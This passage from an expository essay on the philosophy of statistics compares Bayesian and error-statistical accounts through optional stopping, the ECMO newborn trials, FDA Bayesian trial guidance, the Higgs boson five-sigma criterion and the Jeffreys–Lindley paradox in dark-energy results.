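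Individual scientists make a similar calculation about their careers. Physicists wrote more than 200 papers inspired by OPERA in six months, although almost none of them expected the result to survive. Amelino-Camelia explains that many preferred a one in ten thousand chance of contributing to a major discovery over the certainty of doing sound work of marginal importance. This figure is too high for most of them, because the papers offered competing explanations and most would have been wrong even if OPERA had been right. If exactly one of 200 papers would have been correct in that case, the average paper's chance was one in two million. But some of the work had other benefits, such as bringing neutrino specialists together with experts on measuring travel times.

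Error statistics provides *d*, the power of the test, for this calculation. A funder who ignores it may pay for an experiment that would teach nothing if it failed. Error statisticians can also point out that an experiment shares a fault with an earlier one, as the short-pulse run did. But they do not supply *p*. If a funder receives two equally well-designed proposals, one on prions and one on telepathy, their error probabilities give no reason to prefer either. Mayo would let the funder use background knowledge, such as whether an anomaly had survived earlier checks. But to weigh that knowledge against the cost, the funder needs at least a rough idea of how probable success is.

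Bayesians can correct a mistaken prior as later evidence comes in, so it does limited harm to their beliefs. But if funders reject an idea because of its low prior, they may prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. Amelino-Camelia argues that limited resources force funders to prioritise some research programmes, but that they should still give modest support to new methods that seem less promising than established ones. This support would pay for many failures. It would also give funders some evidence about how often they had underestimated an idea, which they cannot get if they reject every unlikely proposal.

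## Clinical trials: when to stop and what to approve

In a clinical trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to different treatments and compare the results. They also have to decide when to end the trial. If they stop too early, they may mistake luck for a real benefit, but if they continue too long, some patients get the worse treatment needlessly. Bayesians and error statisticians disagree about whether the rule for stopping affects what the data show. Both also have to explain how evidence should lead to a decision to use or approve a treatment.

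### The same results under two plans

Suppose half the patients with some illness recover without treatment. Researchers give a new drug to twelve patients, and nine recover. They want to test the hypothesis that the drug makes no difference, meaning that each patient's chance of recovery is still 0.5.

If the researchers had planned to treat exactly twelve patients, the one-sided p-value is the chance of nine or more recoveries, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If they had planned to continue until the third failure, the p-value is the chance of needing at least twelve patients. That is the chance of no more than two failures among the first eleven, which is 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant only under the second plan, although the patients and their outcomes are the same.

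Write *p* for the drug's true recovery rate. The likelihoods are

- 220 × p⁹ × (1 − p)³ if the researchers planned to treat twelve patients, and
- 55 × p⁹ × (1 − p)³ if they planned to stop at the third failure.

The results could have occurred in 220 different orders under the first plan but only 55 under the second, which requires the last result to be a failure. These numbers don't depend on p, so they cancel when a Bayesian compares one recovery rate with another. With a flat prior, the probability that the drug helps is 0.95 under either plan.

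A Bayesian regards the plan as a fact about the researchers' intentions, which had no effect on whether patients recovered. An error statistician replies that a p-value describes a procedure, and that the two plans have different chances of misleading the researchers because they could have produced different sets of results. The choice of plan only roughly halves the p-value in this example, but it matters much more when the decision to stop depends on the p-value.

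### Sampling until the result is significant

Suppose a researcher tests a useless treatment, calculates the p-value after each batch of patients, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. This practice is called optional stopping. The chance of a false positive grows with the number of times the researcher checks.

| Checks, after equal batches | Chance of a significant result by then |
|---|---|
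| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A researcher who can keep adding patients and testing the results indefinitely is certain to get a statistically significant result eventually, even if the treatment has no effect. This is because the distance between the average result and zero, measured in standard errors, moves up and down by chance and will at some point cross any fixed threshold. Error statisticians allow a trial to stop early, but they require stronger evidence at each check than they would for a single test at the end. With five checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent.

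The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage accepted these facts in 1963 but blamed significance tests for them. They wrote, in a passage Mayo quotes, that the data mean "exactly the same as" they would if the researcher had planned that number of observations from the start. This follows from the likelihood principle, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the recorded data. If a doctor ended a trial because of something she noticed but didn't record, her decision would also be evidence.

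Optional stopping can mislead Bayesians too, as the statistician Peter Armitage pointed out in 1962. Suppose a Bayesian with a flat prior stops a trial when the average observed effect is two standard errors from zero. She will then be about 98 percent sure that the treatment has an effect in the observed direction. But she is certain to reach this point eventually even if the treatment has no effect.

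The American statistician Jerome Cornfield answered in 1966 that anyone who worries about rejecting a true hypothesis must think it might be true, and should therefore give it some prior probability. A flat prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability. Suppose instead that some prior probability goes to "no effect", and that the alternative is a bell curve of possible effects, centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the spread among patients. If the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero after 10 patients, the Bayes factor favours an effect by a factor of 1.7. At the same distance, it favours no effect by a factor of 1.5 after 100 patients and 15 after 10,000. A researcher who reaches significance only after a very large number of patients therefore has evidence against an effect. If the treatment has exactly no effect, the chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of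 20 in favour of one is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the researcher checks.

Mayo objects to optional stopping because it produces many errors, not because she thinks the tested hypothesis is probably true. She also sees a danger in Cornfield's remedy, because giving a large share of the prior probability to "no effect" makes it easy to miss small effects. The limit of 1 in 20 also fails if the researcher picks the alternative after seeing the data. If the alternative is the effect that best fits the data, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero gives a Bayes factor of 6.8 in favour of that effect, however long the researcher waited for the result.

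Cornfield's reply works best for claims like precognition, where the effect may well be exactly zero. Most treatments probably have some effect, however small. For these, Bayesians can use a prior that makes large effects improbable. If that prior matches how often effects of each size occur, 95 percent of the conclusions they give a 95 percent probability will be correct, whatever the stopping rule. Harrell therefore argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that Bayesians need no correction for repeated checks. But the guarantee depends on the prior, so someone who distrusts the researcher's prior has good reason to ask how the researcher decided to stop.

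### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to show that error statisticians must accept the likelihood principle because it follows from two ideas most of them already accepted.

1. **Conditionality.** If a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence depends only on the experiment that was run. A doctor whose blood sample went to a careful laboratory need not worry that the coin might have sent it to a careless one.
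2. **Sufficiency.** If a detail of the data is equally probable whichever hypothesis is true, given everything else in the data, it adds no evidence.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the researchers in the earlier example treat twelve patients or continue until the third failure, and they get nine recoveries and three failures. Given this result, there is an 80 percent chance that they were following the twelve-patient plan, since 220 is four times 55. That chance is the same whatever the drug's recovery rate, so by sufficiency, learning which plan they followed adds no evidence about the rate. By conditionality, the coin toss doesn't affect the evidence either. The result must therefore provide the same evidence under both plans, even if nobody tossed a coin. The same reasoning applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods.

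Mayo argued in 2014 that this proof is unsound because it relies on two incompatible ways of evaluating the result. An error statistician who ignores which plan the researchers followed has to average over both plans, which gives a p-value of 0.053. Under conditionality, she can't average once she knows the plan, and must report the p-value for that plan, either 0.073 or 0.033. According to Mayo, she therefore never has to say that the two results are equivalent.

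Other philosophers and statisticians still defend the principle, and in 2015 Greg Gandenberger published a new proof meant to avoid objections to Birnbaum's. Birnbaum had abandoned the principle by the end of the 1960s because it gave him no general way to control the probability of misleading conclusions. Mayo seems right that an error statistician can judge an experiment by the plan the researchers followed, as conditionality requires, without accepting that the plan is irrelevant. But this shows only that the error statistician's position is consistent, and a Bayesian can still ask why a patient's doctor should care about the plan.

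### Eleven infants and one

Doctors and statisticians faced these questions in the 1980s when they tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a treatment for dying newborns. An ECMO machine does the work of the lungs. It draws blood from a vein, adds oxygen to it through a membrane and returns it to the body. Doctors used it for persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through a newborn's lungs.

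Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, recounts that about 80 percent of infants with severe cases reportedly died on conventional treatment with ventilators. Several hospitals reported that at least 80 percent survived with ECMO, but they had not compared them with similar infants treated conventionally over the same period.

Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted such a comparison, but they did not want to keep giving half the infants a treatment that seemed much worse. They therefore let each result change the odds for later assignments. They started with an imaginary urn containing one ball for each treatment. To choose an infant's treatment, they drew a ball and then put it back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the same treatment. If the infant died, they added one for the other treatment.

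The first infant received ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. The next eight all received ECMO and survived. Because each survival raised the odds further, the chance of eight ECMO assignments in a row was 27 percent. Two more infants received ECMO after the planned ten, and both survived. All eleven infants who received ECMO survived, and the only infant on conventional treatment, who had also been the most severely ill, died.

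Frequentist statisticians, who, like Mayo, judge methods by their error probabilities, could not agree on a p-value. Begg (1990) compared five p-values in *On Inferences from Wei's Biased Coin Design for Clinical Trials*.

| How the analysis treats the assignments | P-value |
|---|---|
| As fair coin tosses, ignoring the urn | 0.001 |
| As draws from the urn, allowing for all the assignments it could have made | 0.051 |
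| As random, with the numbers on each treatment and the number of deaths fixed (Fisher's exact test) | 0.083 |
| As draws from the urn, with the same numbers fixed | 0.28 |
| As draws from the urn, with the order of deaths and survivals and the numbers on each treatment fixed | 0.62 |

The value of 0.083 is 1/12, the chance, if the treatments were equally good, that the one infant who died would be the one on conventional treatment. The value of 0.62 is so high because a death on conventional treatment adds an ECMO ball to the urn, which makes it more likely that all the later infants will receive ECMO. So if only one infant received conventional treatment, it was probably the infant who died, even if the treatments were equally good. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, compared ways of analysing trials with adaptive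 designs, using the Michigan data as an illustration. They concluded that analysts should not ignore the design, but analysts who follow this advice must still choose among very different numbers.

The urn makes no difference to a Bayesian. Its odds depended on what had happened to earlier infants, not directly on the unknown survival rates, so they cancel out of the calculation. With a flat prior for each survival rate, the probability that ECMO is better is 0.99. It would have been 0.92 even if no infant had received conventional treatment, because a flat prior assumes that conventional treatment saves half the infants on average. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its patients survived with a modified form of ventilation. A Bayesian who gave those patients full weight as evidence about conventional treatment would put the probability that ECMO is better at only 0.67. Bayesians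 avoid having to choose among five p-values, but they have to decide how well conventional treatment works, and the trial provided almost no information about that.

*Statistical Science* published Ware's article in 1989 with replies from other statisticians. One of them, the Bayesian Berry (1989), thought the evidence from Michigan and elsewhere was already ample. Ware and a colleague had complained that the Michigan design would choose ECMO half the time if the two treatments were equally good. Berry answered that this rate would be the same whatever the data, even if equal numbers had received each treatment and only the ECMO patients had survived. He was right that the rate doesn't measure the strength of the actual results, but it does show why other doctors would want more than the trial's official choice of a winner.

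According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the controversy was a major reason researchers rarely used such designs for the next 20 years.

### When to stop assigning infants to the worse treatment

Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston did not think the Michigan trial justified routine use of ECMO, which could cause bleeding in the brain. They began a second trial at two Harvard hospitals in 1986. Their records showed that 11 of 13 infants with severe cases had died on conventional treatment. This figure may have been misleading, because they had searched the records for groups with high death rates.

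The doctors assigned infants at random in blocks of four to keep the two groups nearly equal in size. After four deaths on either treatment, all later infants would receive the other. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, of whom 19 survived.

The result from the 19 randomised infants fell just short of statistical significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.054. The next infant randomised would have received ECMO, and if that infant had survived, the p-value would have been 0.043. Begg (1989) preferred the two-sided value of 0.09 and thought the randomised phase had ended too soon. The two-sided value would have been 0.21 if one more infant had survived on conventional treatment, and 0.31 if one infant had died on ECMO. Begg did not think the 20 later infants helped much, because the trial had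 too few patients on conventional treatment and treating more infants with ECMO could not make up for that.

Ware gave a Bayesian argument for stopping. He divided the prior probability equally among three possibilities: that ECMO was better, equal or worse. After the first 19 infants, the probabilities were 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. When he added the 13 earlier patients, the probability that ECMO was better rose to 0.996. Begg objected that this treated old records as equal to data from a randomised trial. If they were equal, Begg said, there would have been no reason to run the trial.

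Kass and Greenhouse (1989) tried 84 priors meant to represent a cautious but reasonable sceptic. They wanted to use the old records but give them less weight than the new data. The priors they thought most suitable gave a probability of about 0.95 that ECMO was better. A more pessimistic sceptic, who began with a probability of 0.75 that ECMO was worse, could end with a probability of about 0.67 that it was better. Kass and Greenhouse considered the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but probably enough to stop randomising.

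Berry thought the trial should never have started. The researchers asked for consent only after assigning an infant to ECMO, so parents whose infants received conventional treatment did not learn about it. Berry pointed out that 11 of the 13 earlier patients had died on conventional treatment, while only 1 of the 29 infants on ECMO in the new trial died. But the trial also showed the risk of relying on old records, since 60 percent of its patients on conventional treatment survived, compared with 15 percent of the earlier patients.

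Researchers in Britain ran a larger randomised trial in the 1990s. Of 93 infants assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional treatment. By 2006 the researchers planning *CESAR*, a trial of ECMO in adults, described ECMO's benefit for newborns as proven. Berry had been right about which treatment was better. But the benefit was smaller than it had seemed, because conventional treatment saved a larger share of infants than the old records suggested, and ECMO saved a smaller share than it had in the early trials.

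### Accepting a hypothesis and acting on it

Begg admitted that he would have chosen ECMO for his own child, and would have done so even if 7 of 9 infants had survived with it and 6 of 10 without it. Those results would have established almost nothing about which treatment was better. But a parent has to choose one, and a small advantage is enough reason if nothing counts against it.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory of hypothesis tests in the 1930s, treated testing as a kind of decision. They looked for rules of behaviour that would rarely lead people into error over many uses, and did not expect a test to show whether a particular hypothesis was true. A type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis, such as concluding that a useless drug works. A type II error is failing to reject a false one, such as missing a drug's real benefit. Researchers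 choose how often to tolerate each error, and should consider which would be worse.

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is making value judgments. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

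Richard Jeffrey, a Bayesian philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let others decide what to do. He argued that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, because people may use the same hypothesis for many purposes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children, so a scientist cannot accept the hypothesis once and for all. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability *is* 0.9. Jeffrey thought this confused having a degree of belief with accepting a claim about it.

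Jeffrey seems right that a single verdict cannot suit every use. But the ECMO researchers could not just report a probability and leave the decisions to others. They had to decide when to stop randomising, and this choice determined which treatment some infants received and how much evidence the researchers could report.

Jeffrey's approach does make it simple to combine evidence with values. Suppose a regulator has to approve or reject a drug. Write *P* for the probability that it works, *A* for the cost of approving a drug that doesn't work, and *R* for the cost of rejecting one that does. The expected cost of approval is (1 − P) × A, and the expected cost of rejection is P × R. Approval has the lower expected cost when

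P > A / (A + R).

If approving a useless drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a useful one, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If the patients will otherwise die and the drug is fairly safe, rejecting a useful drug may be the worse mistake. If it is four times as bad as approving a useless one, the threshold is 0.2.

The same formula shows how the disagreement over priors mattered to the decision to use ECMO. A doctor who put the probability that ECMO was better at 0.95 should have used it unless wrongly using it was more than 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. At a probability of 0.67, the doctor should have used it only if wrongly using it was less than twice as bad. The formula leaves out the option of collecting more data, which is the best choice if the information is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

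Neyman and Pearson's rules can also take into account how harmful each error is, but the best rule still depends on how many drugs work. Suppose a regulator judges 1,000 drugs, counting each missed benefit as 1 unit of harm and each false approval as 9. Companies run trials with a 2.5 percent type I error rate and 90 percent power. Lowering the error rate to 0.5 percent without adding patients would reduce the power to about 75 percent. If only 100 of the drugs work, the stricter rule reduces the total harm from about 213 units to 66. If 900 work, it raises the total from about 113 to 232. The regulator therefore needs a base rate to choose between the rules, even if it assigns no probability to any particular drug.

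Mayo does not share Neyman and Pearson's emphasis on behaviour. She considers a low error rate over many uses necessary for good evidence but not sufficient. The error rate matters to her because it can show how well a test would have exposed a mistake in the particular case. She therefore separates what the data warrant from what to do next. This has the advantage that a company's losses or a patient's desperation cannot change what a trial has shown. It also fits Begg's attitude to ECMO, which he would have chosen for his child before he considered its benefit established. But a regulator still has to decide, and severity cannot replace the probability in the approval formula, just as it could not for the power plant in the first section.

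### What regulators require

Regulators make these decisions using trials designed by companies with a lot of money at stake. They usually require a one-sided type I error rate of at most 2.5 percent, but they also accept Bayesian designs.

Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian design in their 2020 trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, which enrolled more than 43,000 people. A vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it reduces the risk of disease. The companies centred their prior on an efficacy of about 30 percent and gave the prior less weight than two observed cases of the disease. The trial would succeed if the posterior probability that efficacy was above 30 percent exceeded 98.6 percent at the end, or 99.5 percent at an earlier check. The companies chose these thresholds to keep the overall type I error rate at 2.5 percent, so the design also met an error statistician's requirement.

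In the main analysis, 8 of the 170 people who developed COVID-19 had received the vaccine and 162 had received a placebo. The estimated efficacy was 95 percent, and the posterior probability that efficacy was more than 30 percent was above 99.99 percent. The stronger claim that efficacy was above 90 percent has a posterior probability of about 0.98 and passes with a severity of about 0.98. The two accounts give almost the same result here because there were so many cases and the prior was so weak.

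The accounts are harder to reconcile when the prior carries real information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this in January 2026 in draft guidance called *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It describes three ways to decide whether a Bayesian trial has succeeded:

- Companies can set the required posterior probability so that the type I error rate stays at the usual level, as in the vaccine trial.
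- If the prior accurately sums up what people knew before the trial, they can interpret the posterior directly. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a 0.02 probability that it does not, and the FDA can judge whether that is low enough.
- They can choose the rule that minimises expected loss, including the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from not approving an effective one.

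The first option meets Neyman and Pearson's requirements, the second resembles Jeffrey's proposal, and the third makes explicit the value judgments that Rudner described. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA permits Bayesian methods but also expects companies to justify their priors and to show in advance how well their designs would perform.

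Companies most often propose informative priors for rare diseases and for children, because few patients are available. The FDA has accepted evidence from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children, after its reviewers concluded that the disease was similar enough in adults and children. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier trial.

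Using earlier data this way can conflict with the usual limit on errors. Suppose an earlier trial, a quarter the size of the new one, found a benefit two standard errors above zero. If a company pools the two trials and requires a posterior probability of 97.5 percent, the new trial needs a result about 1.2 standard errors above zero. A useless drug would then pass the new trial 12 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent. A Bayesian sees nothing wrong with this, because the earlier patients are evidence too. An error statistician will ask whether the company would have run the new trial if the earlier one had failed. If not, the earlier result may be partly luck, and the company is counting that luck a second time. The FDA acknowledges that the usual error limit may not suit trials that use earlier data this way.

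The guidance also suggests making early stopping harder in a Bayesian trial by using a sceptical prior. This prior treats large benefits as improbable, and it has the most influence when there are few data. Suppose it is centred on no benefit and has as much weight as the data at the first check. If the result is then two standard errors above zero, the probability of a benefit is 0.92, compared with 0.98 under a flat prior. If the result is still two standard errors above zero with four times as many patients, the probability is 0.96. The company therefore needs a stronger result to stop at the first check than later, as it could if it corrected a significance test for repeated checks.

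A company could still choose a prior that favours its drug. The FDA therefore wants companies to fix and justify the prior before the trial starts. It also asks them to simulate how the trial would perform if the prior were wrong, including the case where the drug has no effect.

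## The Higgs boson and dark energy: how many sigma make a discovery

Drug regulators usually accept a trial result about two sigma from no effect, but particle physicists usually wait for five before they announce a discovery. In July 2012 two teams at CERN reported five-sigma evidence for a new particle that turned out to be the Higgs boson. In March 2025 cosmologists reported a result of up to 4.2 sigma against the standard view of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Physicists accepted the Higgs result almost at once but still disagree about dark energy, partly because Bayesian analyses of nearly the same data have found much weaker evidence or none.

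### A bump above the background

The Higgs boson was the last particle to be detected in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and the forces between them other than gravity. The theory required the particle but did not predict its mass. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists smashed protons together and recorded what came out. A Higgs boson would decay almost immediately, for example into two photons whose energies would reveal its mass. Other processes also produce pairs of photons, so physicists looked for a bump, an excess of pairs at one mass.

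Physicists tested the hypothesis that there was only background and no Higgs boson. Statisticians call a hypothesis of no effect a null hypothesis. Five sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million, which is the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least that large.

People often misread this as a 1 in 3.5 million chance that the particle does not exist. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an article on the nature of the discovery, warns against this mistake but then describes the figure as the chance that "a signal in the data is only caused by statistical fluctuations". Mayo has defended similar wording by physicists, which she interprets as describing how often background would fluctuate this much. The physicists may have meant that, but their wording encourages the misreading.

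Calculating the probability that there is no particle requires a prior. Suppose a theory predicted exactly the excess that physicists observed. At five sigma, the Bayes factor in favor of the particle is then exp(5²/2), or about 270,000. If the particle's prior probability was one half, the probability that there is no particle falls to about 1 in 270,000, but if the prior was one in a million, it is still 79 percent.

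### Searching many masses

A p-value also depends on how many places physicists searched. In data from 2011, the ATLAS team found a 2.9-sigma excess near 126 GeV, about 134 times the mass of a proton. At a mass chosen in advance, background would produce such an excess about once in 540 tries. But the team had searched from 110 to 600 GeV, and an excess anywhere in that range would have attracted attention. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reports that background had about a 15 percent chance of producing an excess at least as significant somewhere in the range, equivalent to about one sigma.

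Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local p-value, for one mass, from the global p-value, for the whole search. *Observation of a new boson with mass near 125 GeV* (2013), from the rival CMS team, gives the correction as

global p-value = local p-value + C × exp(−z²/2),

where z is the local significance in sigma. Physicists find C by simulating many experiments in which the particle does not exist. The ATLAS figures for 2011 imply a C of about 10.

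With the data from 2012, the ATLAS excess grew to 5.9 sigma locally. *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012) puts the global significance at 5.1 sigma for the full range of masses and 5.3 sigma for 110 to 150 GeV, a range that earlier evidence had left mostly open. The correction from local to global significance therefore depends partly on a judgment about which masses to count. A Bayesian must make a similar judgment when spreading the prior probability of a Higgs boson over its possible masses.

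The CMS team reached five sigma with its two most sensitive kinds of decay. When it added others, as planned, the figure fell to 4.9. Under a strict threshold, this would have fallen just short of a discovery, but two separate detectors had found a particle at about the same mass and rate, and physicists reasonably treated it as a discovery.

### Lindley's questions

That month the British statistician Anthony O'Hagan sent fellow Bayesians some questions prompted by Dennis Lindley. He asked why physicists demanded such extreme evidence. To a Bayesian, this would make sense only if the particle had been very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous, and neither seemed true. He also asked whether physicists were completely committed to frequentist methods, and whether anyone had told them what bad science this was. He wondered whether even this p-value might be misleading,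 since with enough data a test can reject almost any null hypothesis that is not exactly true.

In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) traces the five-sigma threshold to the 1960s, when physicists searched large numbers of graphs for new particles and many of the bumps they found later disappeared. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. He told experimenters they could publish smaller bumps but should treat them only as reasons to repeat the experiment. The threshold was, among other things, a rough correction for searching in many places. Physicists who apply it to a global p-value, which already includes that correction, are partly correcting twice.

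The threshold also guards against underestimated systematic errors. Lyons notes that if these errors dominate and are twice as large as a team thinks, a five-sigma result is only 2.5 sigma, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000. Cousins adds that the absence of a Higgs boson was somewhat plausible and that a false claim would have been damaging after such a long and public search. This is a partial concession to O'Hagan, since it explains the threshold by prior belief and the consequences of error.

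His worry about large amounts of data did not apply here, because the Standard Model predicted how strong the signal should be. For a Higgs boson of the observed mass, ATLAS should typically have found an excess of 4.9 sigma, and it found 6.0 before a small correction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Bayes factor in favour of the predicted particle is about 36 million, or 360,000 after dividing by 100 to allow for the unknown mass.

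Mayo points out that physicists next made the Standard Model's Higgs boson the new null hypothesis and looked for departures from its predicted properties. Many hoped to find one, because it would have pointed to new physics. Early data showed more two-photon decays than the theory predicted, but the excess faded as data accumulated. In Mayo's view, the tests kept physicists from announcing the new physics they wanted, and physicists learned from the non-significant results how large any remaining departure could be.

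Cousins also describes how physicists checked whether the predicted values lay within the ranges the data allowed. For one property, parity, they reported a p-value for each of the two rival hypotheses. This fits Mayo's view that scientists test a theory one part at a time, though Bayesians could have obtained similar ranges with a weak prior.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

O'Hagan's last question alludes to a paradox that Lindley published in 1957, building on work by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys. The paradox is that a result can be highly significant and still favour the null hypothesis.

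Suppose researchers measure an average x with standard error s, so that it lies z = x/s sigma from zero. The null hypothesis says that the true value is exactly zero. The alternative gives the true value a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ (tau). If the null hypothesis is true, x varies only through measurement error and has variance s². If the alternative is true, x also varies because the true value could lie anywhere under the prior, so its variance is s² + τ². Write r for τ²/s². Dividing the height of the first bell curve at x by the height of the second gives

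Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + r) × exp[−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)].

When r, the ratio of the prior variance to the squared standard error, is a million, √(1 + r) is about 1,000 and r/(1 + r) is almost 1. At three sigma, the Bayes factor is then 1,000 × exp(−4.5), or about 11 to 1 in favor of the null hypothesis. At five sigma, it is 1,000 × exp(−12.5) = 0.0037, or about 270 to 1 against the null.

A result three sigma from zero is improbable if the true value is zero. But the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over a range about a thousand times as wide as the measurement error, so a result that close to zero is even less probable under the alternative. Which hypothesis the result favors depends heavily on the width of that range.

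| Prior's standard deviation, in standard errors | Bayes factor at three sigma | Bayes factor at five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 for an effect | 24,000 to 1 for an effect |
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 for the null | 2,700 to 1 for an effect |
| 1,000 | 11 to 1 for the null | 270 to 1 for an effect |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 to 1 for the null | 4 to 1 for the null |

At three sigma, the two-sided p-value is 1 in 370, but the most favourable width for a prior of this shape gives only 18 to 1 in favour of an effect. As researchers collect more data, the standard error shrinks, so a prior of fixed width corresponds to a lower row of the table.

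The paradox also requires giving one exact value a substantial prior probability. With a flat prior, which puts no special weight on zero, the two accounts would give the same number, as they did for the water temperature. Mayo objects to the special weight because she thinks statistical tests should probe for specific errors rather than give strong support to an exact hypothesis.

Lyons gives a related example that needs no prior. The null hypothesis predicts 1 event and its rival predicts 10. Experimenters see 10, which is about five sigma above the null hypothesis's prediction and favours the rival by more than a million to 1. They then collect ten times as much data, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and they see 31 events. This is again about five sigma above the null hypothesis's prediction, but the likelihoods now favour the null hypothesis by about 100 million to 1. The result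 is also about seven sigma below the rival's prediction, and Cousins says that a physicist in such a situation would doubt both hypotheses. As in Mayo's swan example, the likelihoods favour one hypothesis over the other even though both fit the data badly.

### When a null hypothesis deserves special weight

Many statisticians dismiss the paradox because they think no null hypothesis is exactly true. In the social sciences, for example, two groups of people nearly always differ a little. Cousins replies that physicists often do believe their null hypotheses, or at least believe them true to far greater precision than anyone can measure. They expect the Standard Model to remain correct as a limit of some deeper theory, just as Newton's mechanics is the low-speed limit of relativity. Proton decay is an extreme case, which the Standard Model allows only at a rate that includes a factor of about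 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

Cousins also cites the record of past searches. Many quantities physicists look for cannot be negative, but random error can push an estimate below zero. If the true value is close to zero, this should happen about half the time, and in practice it does. Hundreds of searches for physics beyond the Standard Model had also failed to reject the Standard Model. A Bayesian can therefore use evidence about earlier null hypotheses in the same field to defend giving the null hypothesis special weight.

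A particular width for the alternative is harder to defend. In the 1980s Cousins worked on a search for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above about 1 in 10⁸, and the first version of the new experiment could measure rates to within about 1 in 10¹¹. He put the probability of a new force that would cause the decay at perhaps 1 percent, and the width of the alternative close to 1 in 10⁸, or about 1,000 standard errors. Since a rate cannot be negative, only half the bell curve applies. A three-sigma signal would then have favoured the null hypothesis by about 6 to 1, lowering the probability of the new force from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, while a five-sigma signal would have raised it to 84 percent.

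But Cousins notes that many physicists think in orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ is equally probable, the same three-sigma signal favours the new force by about 10 to 1. Both priors seem reasonable, and more data would not necessarily make them agree. Jeffreys suggested using the error of a single measurement as the prior's width, but a modern detector combines so many measurements and calibrations that nobody can say what counts as a single measurement. The objection about width is therefore serious, especially when someone publishes a Bayes factor for readers with different priors. It is less serious when a theory predicts the size of the effect, as the Standard Model did for the Higgs boson.

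### Whether dark energy is changing

In 1998 two teams used exploding stars, or supernovae, to show that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The standard cosmological model attributes this to a dark energy whose density never changes. To test this, cosmologists use the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, w, which is always −1 if the density is constant. They let it vary as

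w = w₀ + wₐ × (1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0, so it is an exact null hypothesis inside a broader alternative.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use this distance as a ruler to trace the universe's expansion. The DESI team combined its measurements with three collections of supernovae and with the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. In *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) compare the team's significances with their own Bayes factors.

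| Data | DESI team's significance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 sigma | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Both, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| Both, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| Both, with DES-SN5YR supernovae | 4.2 sigma | 28 to 1 for changing |
| Both, with DES-SN5YR recalibrated | not in the team's analysis | 1.3 to 1 for constant |

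Ong and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In the second row, the best-fitting form of changing dark energy makes the data about 500 times as probable as constant dark energy does. But their prior lets w₀ range from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2. Most of those values fit the data badly, so averaging over the full range removes the whole advantage.

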